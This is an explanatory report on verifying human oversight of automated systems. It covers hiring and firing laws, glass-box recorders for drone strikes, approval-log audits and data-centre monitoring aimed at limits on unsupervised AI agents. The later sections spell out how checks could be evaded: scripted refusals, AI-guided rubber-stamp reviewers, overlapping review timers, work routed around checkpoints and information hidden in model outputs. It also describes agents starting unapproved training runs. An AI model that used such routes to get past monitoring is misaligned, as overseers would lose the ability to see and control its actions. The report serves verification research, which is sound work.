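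New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion that people have reached. If software scores applicants and the employer says its recruiters give the score the same weight as work experience, the law does not apply, and only the employer knows whether the recruiters actually weigh the two equally.

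*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what an ordinary applicant could see by having 155 student investigators look for the documents that the law requires from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). Some of the other 373 may have used no hiring software, or used it in a way the law does not cover, so the figures do not support the claim in *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, an article by the news site PYMNTS, that only 18 of the 391 had complied. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no documents cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law.

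Later work found the same pattern. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 in the city and had difficulty locating them. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, software vendors and employers worked out its meaning in practice. These parties largely had an interest in reading it narrowly.

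The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did not make up for this. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the agency's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The audit criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the agency had found one possible breach, and the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 that it had missed.

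According to a summary of the audit on the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits. Employers who broke the law by not disclosing therefore also hid the breach. Still, the auditors found 17 possible breaches where the agency found one, which suggests that the agency also searched poorly. The law's poor record therefore does not prove that it was unenforceable. The consultancy DCI Consulting reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised improvements.

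The auditors in New York looked for missing documents. They did not assess whether recruiters exercised any judgement, because the law gave them no reason to. An employer fell outside the law if it claimed that its recruiters were in charge, and nobody was responsible for checking the claim.

### California's ban on firing by software alone

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on 30 September 2026 that limits how employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely "solely" on such a system for these decisions. An employer that "primarily relies" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, either from the data behind the output or from other information, such as personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's own work. If the reviewer cannot corroborate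 the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the worker.

Another article on the same site, *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), gives the example of software that reads an employee's timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. A person checks the employee's file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer cannot dismiss the employee based on the report. The review catches the mistake because the file contains a fact that the timecards do not. However, the statute does not require reviewers to look beyond the data the software used, and a reviewer who uses only that data could easily repeat the software's mistake.

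California workers get more help spotting a breach than New York's applicants do. An employer that relies primarily on an automated system for such a decision must tell the employee so in writing, state that a person corroborated the result, and name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the data used. The state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

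But the law does not define "primarily relies", and the duties to corroborate and to notify both depend on that phrase. An employer that describes the software as one factor among several need not send the notice that would prompt the employee to ask questions. New York employers could avoid their law's requirements in the same way.

An earlier version, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have made the use of such software easier to see. It required notice before use in most cases, covered hiring and most other employment decisions, and protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" on firms that use even innocuous tools, as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.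 The version that passed would not protect a driver who works as a contractor, as drivers for ride-hailing apps usually do in California. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how employers will respond.

### Reviewers who try and still fail

All these laws are based on the assumption that a person who really reviews a decision will improve it. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), for which he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, while others stressed the official's discretion or called for meaningful human input. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. They defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse.

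Green also thinks that policies requiring human oversight do harm. An agency can justify adopting a faulty tool by pointing to the official who is supposed to catch its errors, then blame that official when something goes wrong. He would make agencies justify their use of an algorithm beforehand and produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve.

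His argument concerns government decisions about individuals, and it would apply to some purposes of an autonomy limit more than others. If the aim is to slow AI development, a reviewer who spends 16 minutes on each release helps even if she catches nothing, because she slows down the payroll firm's agents. If the aim is to stop dangerous actions, her review might cost the firm a great deal without making anyone safer. The firm would also find it easier to persuade itself that skipping the review did no harm.

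### Firms that were not hiding

Uber's privacy notice told drivers that it used automated decision-making to deactivate accounts for fraud. SCHUFA's scoring was its ordinary business. The courts had to decide how to classify practices that the companies largely admitted to. Neither company seems to have tried to hide its use of software, whereas a company that secretly broke an autonomy limit would deny having the system at all.

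It would also leave fewer people with a reason to complain. OQ knew she had no loan, and the drivers knew they had lost their income. When an agent runs an unapproved experiment or ships code without review, nobody is notified of a decision against them. Local Law 144 shows what can happen when the people affected cannot easily see a breach, though those applicants at least knew they had applied for a job.

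Uber lost its case because it had no examples of reviewers who changed an outcome. That test would be weak against a company that expected an inspection and planned to cheat, because the company could have a few employees overturn minor decisions each week, or could invent interview notes. Neither the Uber case nor the SCHUFA case required judges to detect forged records.

The delays also matter, because five years from complaint to ruling would be far too long if a secret lead in AI research compounded. But these were ordinary civil and administrative cases with no emergency powers, and governments that feared a decisive lead would presumably move faster. New York's record also comes from a city consumer agency, so it is weak evidence of what well-funded inspectors with access to a company's systems could find.

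The gains from cheating were small in all of these cases. Uber would have saved the wages of a review team, and a New York employer would have saved the cost of an audit. A firm or state that expected automated research to put it far ahead of its rivals could afford to spend much more on concealment. Unlike Uber, it could also run its agents on chips that no court or regulator knows about. Requiring it to prove that its reviewers do real work would not help then, because nobody would know that there was anything to review.

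## Proving that a person controlled a particular action

The judges in the Uber case wanted evidence that a person had influenced particular decisions, and Uber could not supply it. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) outlines a way to collect such evidence at the moment of each decision. It was written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that favours banning autonomous weapons. The paper addresses a harder case than Uber's, because an army at war has strong reasons to cheat and to keep its records secret. UN talks have not yet produced a treaty that could use the scheme.

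### The software switch

A remotely controlled drone carries cameras, weapons and a computer, and a distant operator watches the video and decides what to attack. An autonomous drone can be the same aircraft with software that chooses the target and fires. The US Department of Defense uses the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons in between, whose software finds, tracks and ranks targets but waits for a person's order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann point out that a state could remove the wait with a software switch. Even a plain remote-controlled drone with good sensors might need only a new program to become autonomous.

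Inspectors could not rely on reading the software to prove that a person controlled an action, because armed forces would consider this far too intrusive. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that a state could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. Nuclear missiles were easier to inspect. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their different warheads, and argues that AI systems have no equivalent physical measurement.

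A ban on all armed drones would avoid the problem of proving human control, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries own armed drones, and Altmann doubts that they will give them up soon. Gubrud and Altmann expect that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under autonomous control, which states would find hard to hide on a large scale. Tests of software agents are easier to hide, because a developer can run them indoors on the chips it uses for everything else.

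Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it, instead of trying to prove what a weapon could do.

### What the recorders store

Suppose that at 14:03:10 an operator orders a drone to fire a missile. The control console stores the video and other data that the operator saw, footage of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands the console received. It also stores codes that identify the operator and the commander responsible. The codes could be held on physical keys that the two people must guard, and the weapon would not work without the keys. The state keeps this record, which runs from just before the operator selects the target until the order to fire.

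If the record is genuine, it shows that somebody with the operator's key worked the controls while certain images were on the screen, but it does not firmly establish who. Gubrud and Altmann concede that tying a command to a particular person is "difficult", and one soldier can lend another a key. A state could also film someone pressing buttons while software issued the real command.

A recorder at the console then stores a hash of the record, together with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a *glass box* because anyone could examine its hardware and software. Because of the hash, a state can't make up a better record after an accusation. It would have to prepare a false one before the attack or produce it within seconds.

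The drone carries a second glass box, which detects the missile launch and stores the time, say 14:03:12, with a hash of the drone's data. This box also stores the hash and time stamp that the console sends to the drone, which shows that the drone and the console were in contact. The order came two seconds before the launch, so it could have caused the launch.

This second glass box makes cheating considerably harder because it records the launch directly, without relying on data from the console. A launch with no matching console code would need explaining, although a broken radio link could also cause one. But an order recorded before a launch doesn't prove that the order caused it. The drone's software might have decided on its own to fire at 14:03:12, with the order at 14:03:10 sent only for show. The scheme also covers only weapons that a state registers, so an unregistered drone would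 leave no codes.

Many drones destroy themselves when they hit their target. Altmann suggests that, just before the attack, these drones should send their data to the control station, where a computer would hash it. He acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work.

### Inspection and disclosure

Inspectors from an international treaty organisation would visit periodically to download the codes and check that the glass boxes work. Altmann would also let a state transmit the codes through a secure server. Gubrud and Altmann say a thief who stole the organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". The hashes would be unreadable, but their time stamps would reveal how many attacks a state had made and when.

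The organisation would later ask for the full records of some attacks, hash them and compare the results with the codes it already held. Under Altmann's proposal, it would choose the attacks at random or when another party raised doubts. He expects a delay of months, but probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer help the enemy. The state could reveal only the details the inquiry needed if it had hashed the parts of each record separately, because nobody can check one part against a hash of the whole.

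Altmann gives two signs that would justify a challenge: a reaction too fast for a person, and a swarm of drones that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control. For example, if 40 groups attacked different targets in the same minute and the state had only five operators available, each operator would have had to direct eight attacks in that minute. An outside observer might notice this without seeing any of the state's records.

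If a state refused to hand over a record, the organisation would have grounds for suspicion but no proof. Altmann thinks political will is the main problem. He does not see the technology as a big hurdle, since armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. He also writes that researchers still need to study systematically how a state might cheat. Gubrud and Altmann called their proposal a conceptual sketch, so claims that it is hard to defeat remain untested.

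### Whether the operator exercised judgement

Even a complete and truthful record could describe an approval that was only nominal. Gubrud and Altmann noticed this problem in the Pentagon's rules, which require a human operator to "select" the target of a semi-autonomous weapon. They ask whether the operator must move a cursor over the target or can just say "Go" if the screen shows only one target.

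The proposed standards would apply to both the commander and the operator. The commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians, and weigh the expected harm, without relying on the machine's assessment. A commander who lacks the information to do this must hold fire. The operator must refuse to use a system that does not give firm control over what it attacks. The console could also require one deliberate action to select a target and another to fire. These standards are demanding because much of the reason to build a semi-autonomous weapon is to have software sort the targets.

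Suppose the screen shows a vehicle labelled as an enemy truck, and the operator selects it and fires four seconds later. The hashes match and the times are in the right order. An investigator could see the label, the clarity of the video and the four-second delay in the record, and together these would be good evidence that the operator had accepted the label without checking it. But if the operator had waited 40 seconds, the investigator could not tell whether they had spent the time studying the vehicle or had already made up their mind.

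### Tracing commands inside the machine

The glass boxes record what happened in each attack. Inspectors could also examine in advance which functions an AI can control. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) argues that they could do this without reading all of a machine's software.

A drone consists of many subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapon release. Mittelsteadt would let the state close most of them to inspectors, who would assume that the closed ones contain AI. The state would open the weapon-release subsystem, and inspectors would trace where its commands come from. They could rule out AI control of firing if the subsystem accepts orders to fire only through an open channel from a human operator, but not if a closed subsystem can give those orders.

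The designers could make this easier to check by sending every command for the weapon through a *checkpoint*, a short piece of software that accepts only certain commands from certain sources. For example, it could let a navigation AI supply target coordinates but block that AI's orders to fire. Inspectors would then only have to understand a small program instead of the whole drone.

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that an inspection gives certainty only briefly, because engineers can change the code as soon as it ends. He suggests that inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with the hash of the code they find on later visits. They could also attach a sensor that picks up the faint radio emissions of a running computer and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. In research funded by the US military, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time.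 But ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming also change these emissions, and nobody has built the sensor he describes.

He also proposes that inspectors look for AI chips in the weapon-release subsystem. This would be a useful first check, but ordinary processors can also run AI and may be enough for a small drone. Many existing weapons also have subsystems that engineers could not easily separate.

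### Why armies might not accept these checks

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that states would accept such checks on weapons. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so even a narrow inspection carries a risk. They also describe a way round Mittelsteadt's checkpoint. A drone that cannot fire on its own could receive its orders from an automated system elsewhere instead of a human operator. The drone would then need constant contact with that system, which jamming can break, so a state that cheated this way would lose some of the advantage of autonomy.

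Harack and colleagues see problems with recorders too. A drone that operates for months may not have room to store its own records. If the military stores them at a base instead, inspectors have to ask whether they are genuine. Anyone examining a disputed attack would inevitably learn something about the state's equipment and personnel. A long delay before the examination would reduce that danger, but it could also reduce other states' trust in the result.

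Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they rate rules on AI weapons as verifiable to a "very limited" extent today and a "limited" extent after five years of serious effort. They also write that the logging approach needs no speculative technology, which is close to Altmann's view. The disagreement is mostly about what armies would agree to reveal. A commercial company is much less able to refuse than an army, because a government can compel it to open its records.

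### Recorders for software agents

At the payroll firm, the system that sends new versions to customers could take the place of the weapon. It would act as a checkpoint, accepting a release only with a code from an approver's physical key. A glass box would hash a record of what the approver saw, when she opened it and when she approved it. Inspectors could then examine the release system instead of the agents. The firm could no longer pass a test with well-behaved agents and then run different ones, because no agent could ship anything without a key.

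The firm could keep a second release system that has no glass box, but its customers could expose this by comparing the versions they received with the list of approved ones. Automated AI research has no customers who could make this check, because an agent can run an experiment, read the result and start the next one without anything leaving the company. Inspectors would need a checkpoint inside the company, for instance on the software that assigns chips to experiments, and the company could route work around it more easily than around a checkpoint on releases.

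Storage would be a smaller problem than it is on a drone. If each record took 10 kilobytes, a billion records would take 10 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. Inspectors could also read a random sample instead of every record. If no person had been involved in 1% of a company's approvals, a sample of 400 would include at least one of these about 98% of the time, though inspectors would still have to recognise it as false. Sampling is less effective at catching rare violations. If one approval in 100,000 were false, the same sample would include one only about 0.4% of the time. That one false approval could be for a training run that an agent started without a person's approval, so inspectors would want to check every approval of a large training run and sample the rest.

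### Thirty thousand agents and a thousand reviewers

An army assigns an operator to each attack, but software companies run far more agents than they have people to watch them. Anthropic's main internal platform has 30,000 agents. In a hypothetical case where each agent needed a person's approval every ten minutes and 1,000 reviewers were on duty, each reviewer would get 180 requests an hour and have 20 seconds for each. If each agent asked once an hour, a reviewer would have two minutes per request.

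The time available for each approval is the interval between an agent's requests, multiplied by the number of reviewers and divided by the number of agents. If agents ask less often, reviewers have more time for each request, but each request covers more work. If the roughly one billion decisions that Anthropic's monitor analysed in August all came from these agents, each agent made about 45 an hour.

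| Each agent asks for approval | Requests per reviewer per hour | Time per request | Decisions behind each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 180 | 20 seconds | 7 or 8 |
| Every hour | 30 | 2 minutes | 45 |
| Every 8 hours | 3.75 | 16 minutes | 360 |

Reviewers in every row have less than three seconds per decision. The payroll firm's approvers have sixteen minutes for each release, in which they have to cover some 360 decisions. Reviewers could reasonably skip trivial decisions, such as opening a file, if they could reliably identify them. An AI would probably do that sorting, and the reviewers would then depend on its judgement.

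The agents work around the clock, so the company would need about 4,200 employees on 40-hour weeks to keep 1,000 reviewers on duty. Anthropic's experience suggests that people already struggle to keep up. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Employees responded by building tools that give them an overview and monitoring the agents' work as a whole. This may be a sensible way to supervise agents, but it puts people on the loop, and a rule requiring a person to approve each consequential action would forbid it.

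### What approval logs can reveal

Altmann's signs of cheating in war, too few operators and reactions that are too fast, also apply to office work. Inspectors could look for both in an approval log that records when each reviewer opened and answered each request. A reviewer who approves 300 lines of new code after four seconds has not read them. Inspectors could also check whether reviewers take longer over long changes than short ones, as people who read the changes usually do.

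A company could get around a minimum review time. Its software could keep the "approve" button inactive for two minutes, and a reviewer could open 30 requests at once and let the timers run together. The log would show two minutes for each request, although she had spent four seconds on it. Inspectors would have to count only time that doesn't overlap. If a company's 30,000 agents each requested approval every ten minutes, it would then need 6,000 reviewers on duty to give every request two minutes, or about 25,000 employees to cover every hour of the week. Inspectors can check that number against payrolls and desks, which are much harder to fake than a log. The company could still hire 25,000 people who approve everything, but this would be expensive, and the rule would limit how many agents it could run per employee.

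Refusal rates are harder to interpret, because a careful reviewer of reliable agents would also refuse very little. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A person who handled 180 requests an hour and refused them at that rate would refuse about one every six and a half weeks of full-time work, so inspectors could not conclude much from a month without refusals.

Inspectors could learn more by planting faulty requests among the real ones. A reviewer who catches half of all faults has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing 20 in a row, while one who approves everything unread will miss them all. The inspectors would need access to the company's systems to insert the requests, and a way to stop any approved ones before they did damage. They would also have to keep the company from recognising the planted requests.

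Without planted requests, a company could produce any refusal rate it liked. It could tell its agents to submit some obviously bad requests each day, which reviewers would refuse while approving the real ones. Inspectors could check what the agent did after each refusal. If it never changed its plan or tried again, the request probably had no purpose except to be refused. But a careful company could script the follow-up too.

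Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes oversight measures that Anthropic has proposed for public reporting, including the share of agent activity that is monitored, how long review takes and how often it flags something. Inspectors would want much the same figures, but they would also need to know whether a person or a machine did the review in each case. According to Mint, Anthropic's automated monitor usually responds within seconds, so it would score very well on speed without any person taking part.

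A company could exploit this confusion deliberately by having an AI read every request and tell the human reviewer which ones to refuse. If the AI was accurate, the reviewer would catch most of the planted faults, and she could spend a believable amount of time on each request. The log would look like the work of a conscientious person. Inspectors would have to question her, or watch her work without the AI's advice, to find out that she had decided nothing herself.

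## Checking declared data centres

An approval log covers only the requests that a company submitted to its approval system. To find out whether agents also worked outside that system, inspectors need evidence about everything that ran on the company's chips. Walking through the data centre won't provide that evidence, because the racks look the same whether the chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or running unsupervised agents.

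Harack and colleagues, who doubted that states could verify rules on AI weapons, are more optimistic about data centres. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where computers could examine confidential records without revealing them. Their judgement rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that an agreement might have to cover secret work by armed forces and intelligence agencies.

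### Four things to check

In the scheme that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, companies and states declare which large groups of chips they own and what they ran on them. A verifier then has to establish that:

1. the declared jobs ran as described;
2. those jobs obey the rule;
3. nothing else of any size ran on the declared chips;
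4. nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips.

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the chance of catching a cheat is roughly the chance that the weakest check succeeds. Finding hidden chips is a separate problem, and the other three checks concern data centres that the verifier knows about.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points on its own. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the AI chips, devices that copy data as it moves between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The equipment-based layers are less ready than those that rely on people. After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues concluded that determined cheats could probably get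 round the equipment until researchers solve a long list of problems.

They also limited their study to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. The payroll firm's 400 H100s fall well below that, so a verifier would come across its agents only if the firm rented its chips in a larger data centre.

### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, to record what the data centre does without handing the records to the verifier.

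Suppose a customer sends a question to a model. The device computes a hash of the question and sends only the hash to the verifier, who notes the time. The question then goes to the chips. The model's answer leaves through the same device, which sends the verifier a hash of the answer too. The operator keeps the full text of both. Weeks later, the verifier picks out these two hashes and requires the operator to load the records behind them into a secure facility. Computers there confirm that the records match the hashes, run the model on the question again to see whether it gives the same answer, and test whether the job was allowed. The verifier learns the result of the test without seeing the text.

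As with the drone recorders, the hashes stop the operator from tidying up awkward records afterwards.

Each side would distrust a device that the other had built, since the verifier might hide a transmitter in it and the operator might make it skip some traffic. Cankaya and colleagues address this with optical splitters, simple glass parts that divide a beam of light in two. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything this processor sends out, and the operator can recompute the hashes to confirm that it sent nothing else. Each side therefore has to trust only its own processors. This matters because no known technique can prove that a complex chip is free of hidden sabotage by a capable state.

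The amount of data is manageable. A cluster of 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second would send out 400 million tokens a second. Chat services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, so the cluster would send 80 gigabytes a second, which seven ordinary 100-gigabit links could carry. Keeping all of it would take about 7 petabytes of storage a day. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this storage would be a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

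If the scheme works, it shows that declared jobs account for what left the building, but it does not directly show what the chips did inside. An agent that runs experiments and acts on the results within the same data centre would send out little, so verifiers would also need to monitor activity inside. The devices in Baker and colleagues' second layer could do this by sampling the data that chips exchange during a job. But the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware around the chips, and weaker versions would miss part of the traffic.

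The boundary device also has to be the only connection out of the building, so someone must guard against others. A model's answers can vary slightly from one run to the next, which leaves some room to hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the largest remaining weakness.

Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of what a single 100-gigabit link carries. But other researchers have built similar traffic filters that run at full speed, and financial regulators and armed forces already use the main components. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

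### Re-running a sample

No verifier could repeat all of a data centre's work, but checking a random sample can reveal violations. If one job in every 1,000 breaks the rule, each random check has a 99.9% chance of landing on a lawful job. The chance that 3,000 checks all land on lawful jobs is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

This calculation doesn't depend on the total number of jobs, so 3,000 checks work about as well for a billion jobs as for a million. At eight chips per agent, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could run 12,500 agents, and one-thousandth of its capacity could run about 12. If a verifier sampled jobs in proportion to the compute they used and found no forbidden agents, it could be fairly sure that the operator was not running hundreds of them there.

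Rare violations are as hard to find here as in approval logs. If one job in 100,000 breaks the rule, the verifier would need to check 300,000 jobs for a 95% chance of finding a violation. This calculation also assumes that the verifier recognises every violation in the sample. Suppose one job in 1,000 breaks the rule and the verifier checks 3,000 jobs. The chance of finding a violation is 95% if the test detects every violation, 78% if it detects half of them and 26% if it detects one in ten.

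A rule about which model a company may run is straightforward to check, because a computer can repeat a job and compare the answers. This used to be difficult because AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that makes a large model return identical results every time, supposedly with little loss of speed. This makes rerunning a sample of a company's jobs one of the more practical checks available.

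Training takes longer to check because each step depends on the one before. A verifier would ask for copies of the model that the developer saved during training, pick two consecutive copies at random, and repeat the training between them. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could construct records of training that never happened. Researchers have devised tests that catch the known kinds of forgery, but have run few experiments on these tests and cannot rule out new kinds.

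### Power and bandwidth

Sensors could help show whether a data centre ran anything besides its declared jobs. A verifier would work out how much power those jobs should use and compare that with the meter reading. A much higher reading would suggest undeclared jobs.

The comparison is rough, because chips draw power for many reasons besides useful arithmetic. Baker and colleagues note that a job may use anything from less than 1% to about 90% of a chip's capacity, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. If the verifier's estimate were off by 2%, an invented figure that is generous to the verifier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could have 2,000 chips' worth of unexplained work, enough to run 250 agents. Because of this imprecision, Baker and colleagues think power readings suit rules that can tolerate some undeclared use. The most precise version would also require making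 and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip.

Power use and network traffic can also indicate what kind of work a data centre is doing. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can run a finished model on its own. Network equipment could limit connection speeds so that a cluster could run models but not train them efficiently. Baker and colleagues regard power and network readings as a useful supplement, but too coarse to settle any of the four points on their list. A verifier might learn from them that a data centre is running a model rather than training one, but not which model or for whom.

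### Security features inside the chips

A verifier would get the most direct evidence from the chips. Some chips have *secure boot*, which lets them start only with approved system software. Some also offer *Confidential Computing*, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data and keeps the data hidden from the machine's owner. Together these could let a chip produce a signed certificate that a particular model gave a particular answer to a particular input. Software for a limited kind of certificate already exists. The UK AI Security Institute has also used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests on a model in confidence.

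These features protect ordinary customers reasonably well, but a state that wanted to forge certificates would attack them much harder. Baker and colleagues describe the features' security record as mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after sale, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also describe monitoring devices outside the chip, which engineers can design for security while chip makers keep designing chips for speed.

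Few people have worked on any of this for long. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices, and little or no work on most of the specific problems they list. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a meeting of about 40 people as the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. The field has grown since Baker and colleagues wrote. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems, held by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

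### When the forbidden work is ordinary inference

The methods above were mostly meant to catch a company that trains a forbidden model or leaves a job off its declaration. An unsupervised agent can operate without either violation, because it is a finished model doing inference and its operator can declare every request it makes. The hashes would then match, re-runs would give the same answers, and the power readings would fit the declaration.

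Baker and colleagues' methods can check any rule that concerns measurable properties of the models, data and code that a company uses. Such rules include a cap on training compute, because a computer can count the operations, and a ban on running a particular model. None of the nine example rules that Baker and colleagues list limits how far a model may act without a person. To check such a limit, a verifier would have to find some property of the data that separates supervised from unsupervised work, and the two may differ very little. If the firm with the payroll agents dismissed its two approvers, the agents would run the same model on the same chips and write nearly the same text.

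For an autonomy limit, checking whether declared jobs obey the rule is therefore the weakest of the four checks. Cankaya and colleagues leave it out of their design, which only supplies the records the check would need.

Adding layers of equipment does not help much either in telling whether a job was supervised. If three kinds of equipment each miss an undeclared job 30% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if a verifier uses all three to confirm that a job was honestly described, and then misreads the job's text as supervised work, the extra layers do not correct the error. The equipment can give strong evidence of what text went through the model but almost none of who was supervising it.

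### What agent logs could show

Each time an agent calls the model, it normally sends its instructions, a description of the tools it may use, and the history so far, including the user's messages and the results of earlier steps. So a verifier who obtained the last request of a session could often reconstruct most of what the agent did.

Three invented sessions show what a verifier might look for. The payroll agent takes 400 steps over about 20 hours, which matches the firm's 60 releases a day.

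| | Legal research | Payroll release | Training experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 25 | 400 | 6,000 |
| Duration | 50 minutes | 20 hours | 4 days |
| Messages marked as human | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Most steps between such messages | 3 | 400 | 6,000 |
| Most consequential tool | Search of court cases | Software release | Start of a training run |

Software could extract the run lengths and apply a limit like Osogami's. With a maximum of 100 actions between human messages, the legal session would pass and the other two would fail. The verifier could use the tool descriptions to rank the failures, because an agent that can start training runs deserves a closer look than one that can only search. The descriptions are less informative when the tool is general. An agent that can run commands on a computer can do almost anything, so the verifier would have to read the commands.

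In the payroll case, the alarm would be false, because a person reviews every release. She does so in the release system, so her approval never passes through the model. Many agents leave the same gap. The model proposes an action, and the next request contains the result. In between, someone may have clicked "approve" on another computer, or a setting may have approved the action automatically, and the request may look the same in both cases.

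The time between the proposal and the result is often the only trace of human review. As with the drone operator, a very short gap is good evidence that nobody checked, but a long one proves little. If the result arrives after ten minutes, a person may have studied the proposal, or the command may have taken ten minutes to run.

Session length can also be misleading. Agents hand tasks to one another and resume old jobs from saved notes, so one long piece of unsupervised work may appear as hundreds of short sessions. A verifier would have to link sessions that share files or results, as Osogami's action graph requires, but the inference records may not cover the storage that connects them.

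Verifiers could also apply Altmann's test of too few operators to a whole data centre's logs. If 12,500 agents each took a step every ten seconds, the company would need 37,500 reviewers on duty to spend thirty seconds on every step. A company with 5,000 employees could not have reviewed most steps at that pace, and the verifier can conclude this without deciding whether a person wrote any particular message.

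This argument is strong against a rule that requires approval of every step, but few drafters would write one. If a rule covered only consequential steps, and one step in 100 counted as consequential, the company would need 375 reviewers, which it could plausibly have. The verifier would then again have to judge the content of the logs, to decide which steps were consequential.

### Messages marked as human

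The table counts messages marked as human because a verifier can't directly count messages that people wrote. The program that sends a request to the model labels one part of the text as the user's. The data centre receives the text, the label and an account name, but no keyboard data that would show whether a person typed the text.

Programs write messages in the user's place for ordinary reasons. A scheduled job may ask for a sales summary every morning, or an agent may split up a task and send instructions to other agents, which receive them as if from a user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang include AI systems in their definition of a user for this reason. A message from a program is therefore not evidence of cheating by itself, and a verifier cannot treat the "user" label as evidence of human supervision.

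Hashes and chip certificates don't show whether a researcher typed a message or software generated it, because they are equally valid in both cases. The wording is poor evidence too, because language models write much as people do.

The physical keys that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for weapons operators would help verify the label. Each reviewer would sign her messages with a key, and the data centre would count a message as human only if it had a valid signature. The verifier could then link each approval to a named employee and check whether one person could have signed so many. However, reviewers could lend their keys as easily as soldiers could. The system would also be much easier to introduce at a few AI companies than among the millions of people who use agents through cloud services.

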